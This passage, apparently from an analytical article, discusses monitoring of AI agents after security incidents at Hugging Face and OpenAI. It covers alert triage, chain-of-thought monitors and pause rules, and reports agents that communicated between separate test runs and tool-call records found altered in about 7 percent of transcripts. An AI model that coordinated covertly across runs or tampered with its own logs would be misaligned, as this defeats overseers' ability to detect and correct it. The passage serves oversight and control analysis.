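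Hugging Face had better results with anomaly detection. Its system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. This supports the view that a second check can make harmless novelty manageable. However, Hugging Face gives no false alarm rate, and the intruder had moved through several clusters over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the earlier process was slower.

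A written rule against communication between separate test runs would have applied equally to one agent or 700, and it would have needed no reference data. To enforce it, OpenAI would have had to record the channel the agents used. Agents must also be unable to change the records. METR found altered tool-call records in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This monitoring checks the agents' actions and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes as it works) for signs of behaviour such as deception, data theft and bypassing safeguards. It is therefore closer to prescriptive monitoring than to anomaly detection. This is the company's own claim about an incident whose details it already knew, and the company reports no false alarm rate.

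OpenAI now also expects its teams to pause an activity if they receive an urgent alert about it and can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Under this rule, staff couldn't have let the test continue after the June 27 alert just because they had traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. But the rule is practical only if false alarms are rare or quick to dismiss, because each unresolved one stops legitimate work.
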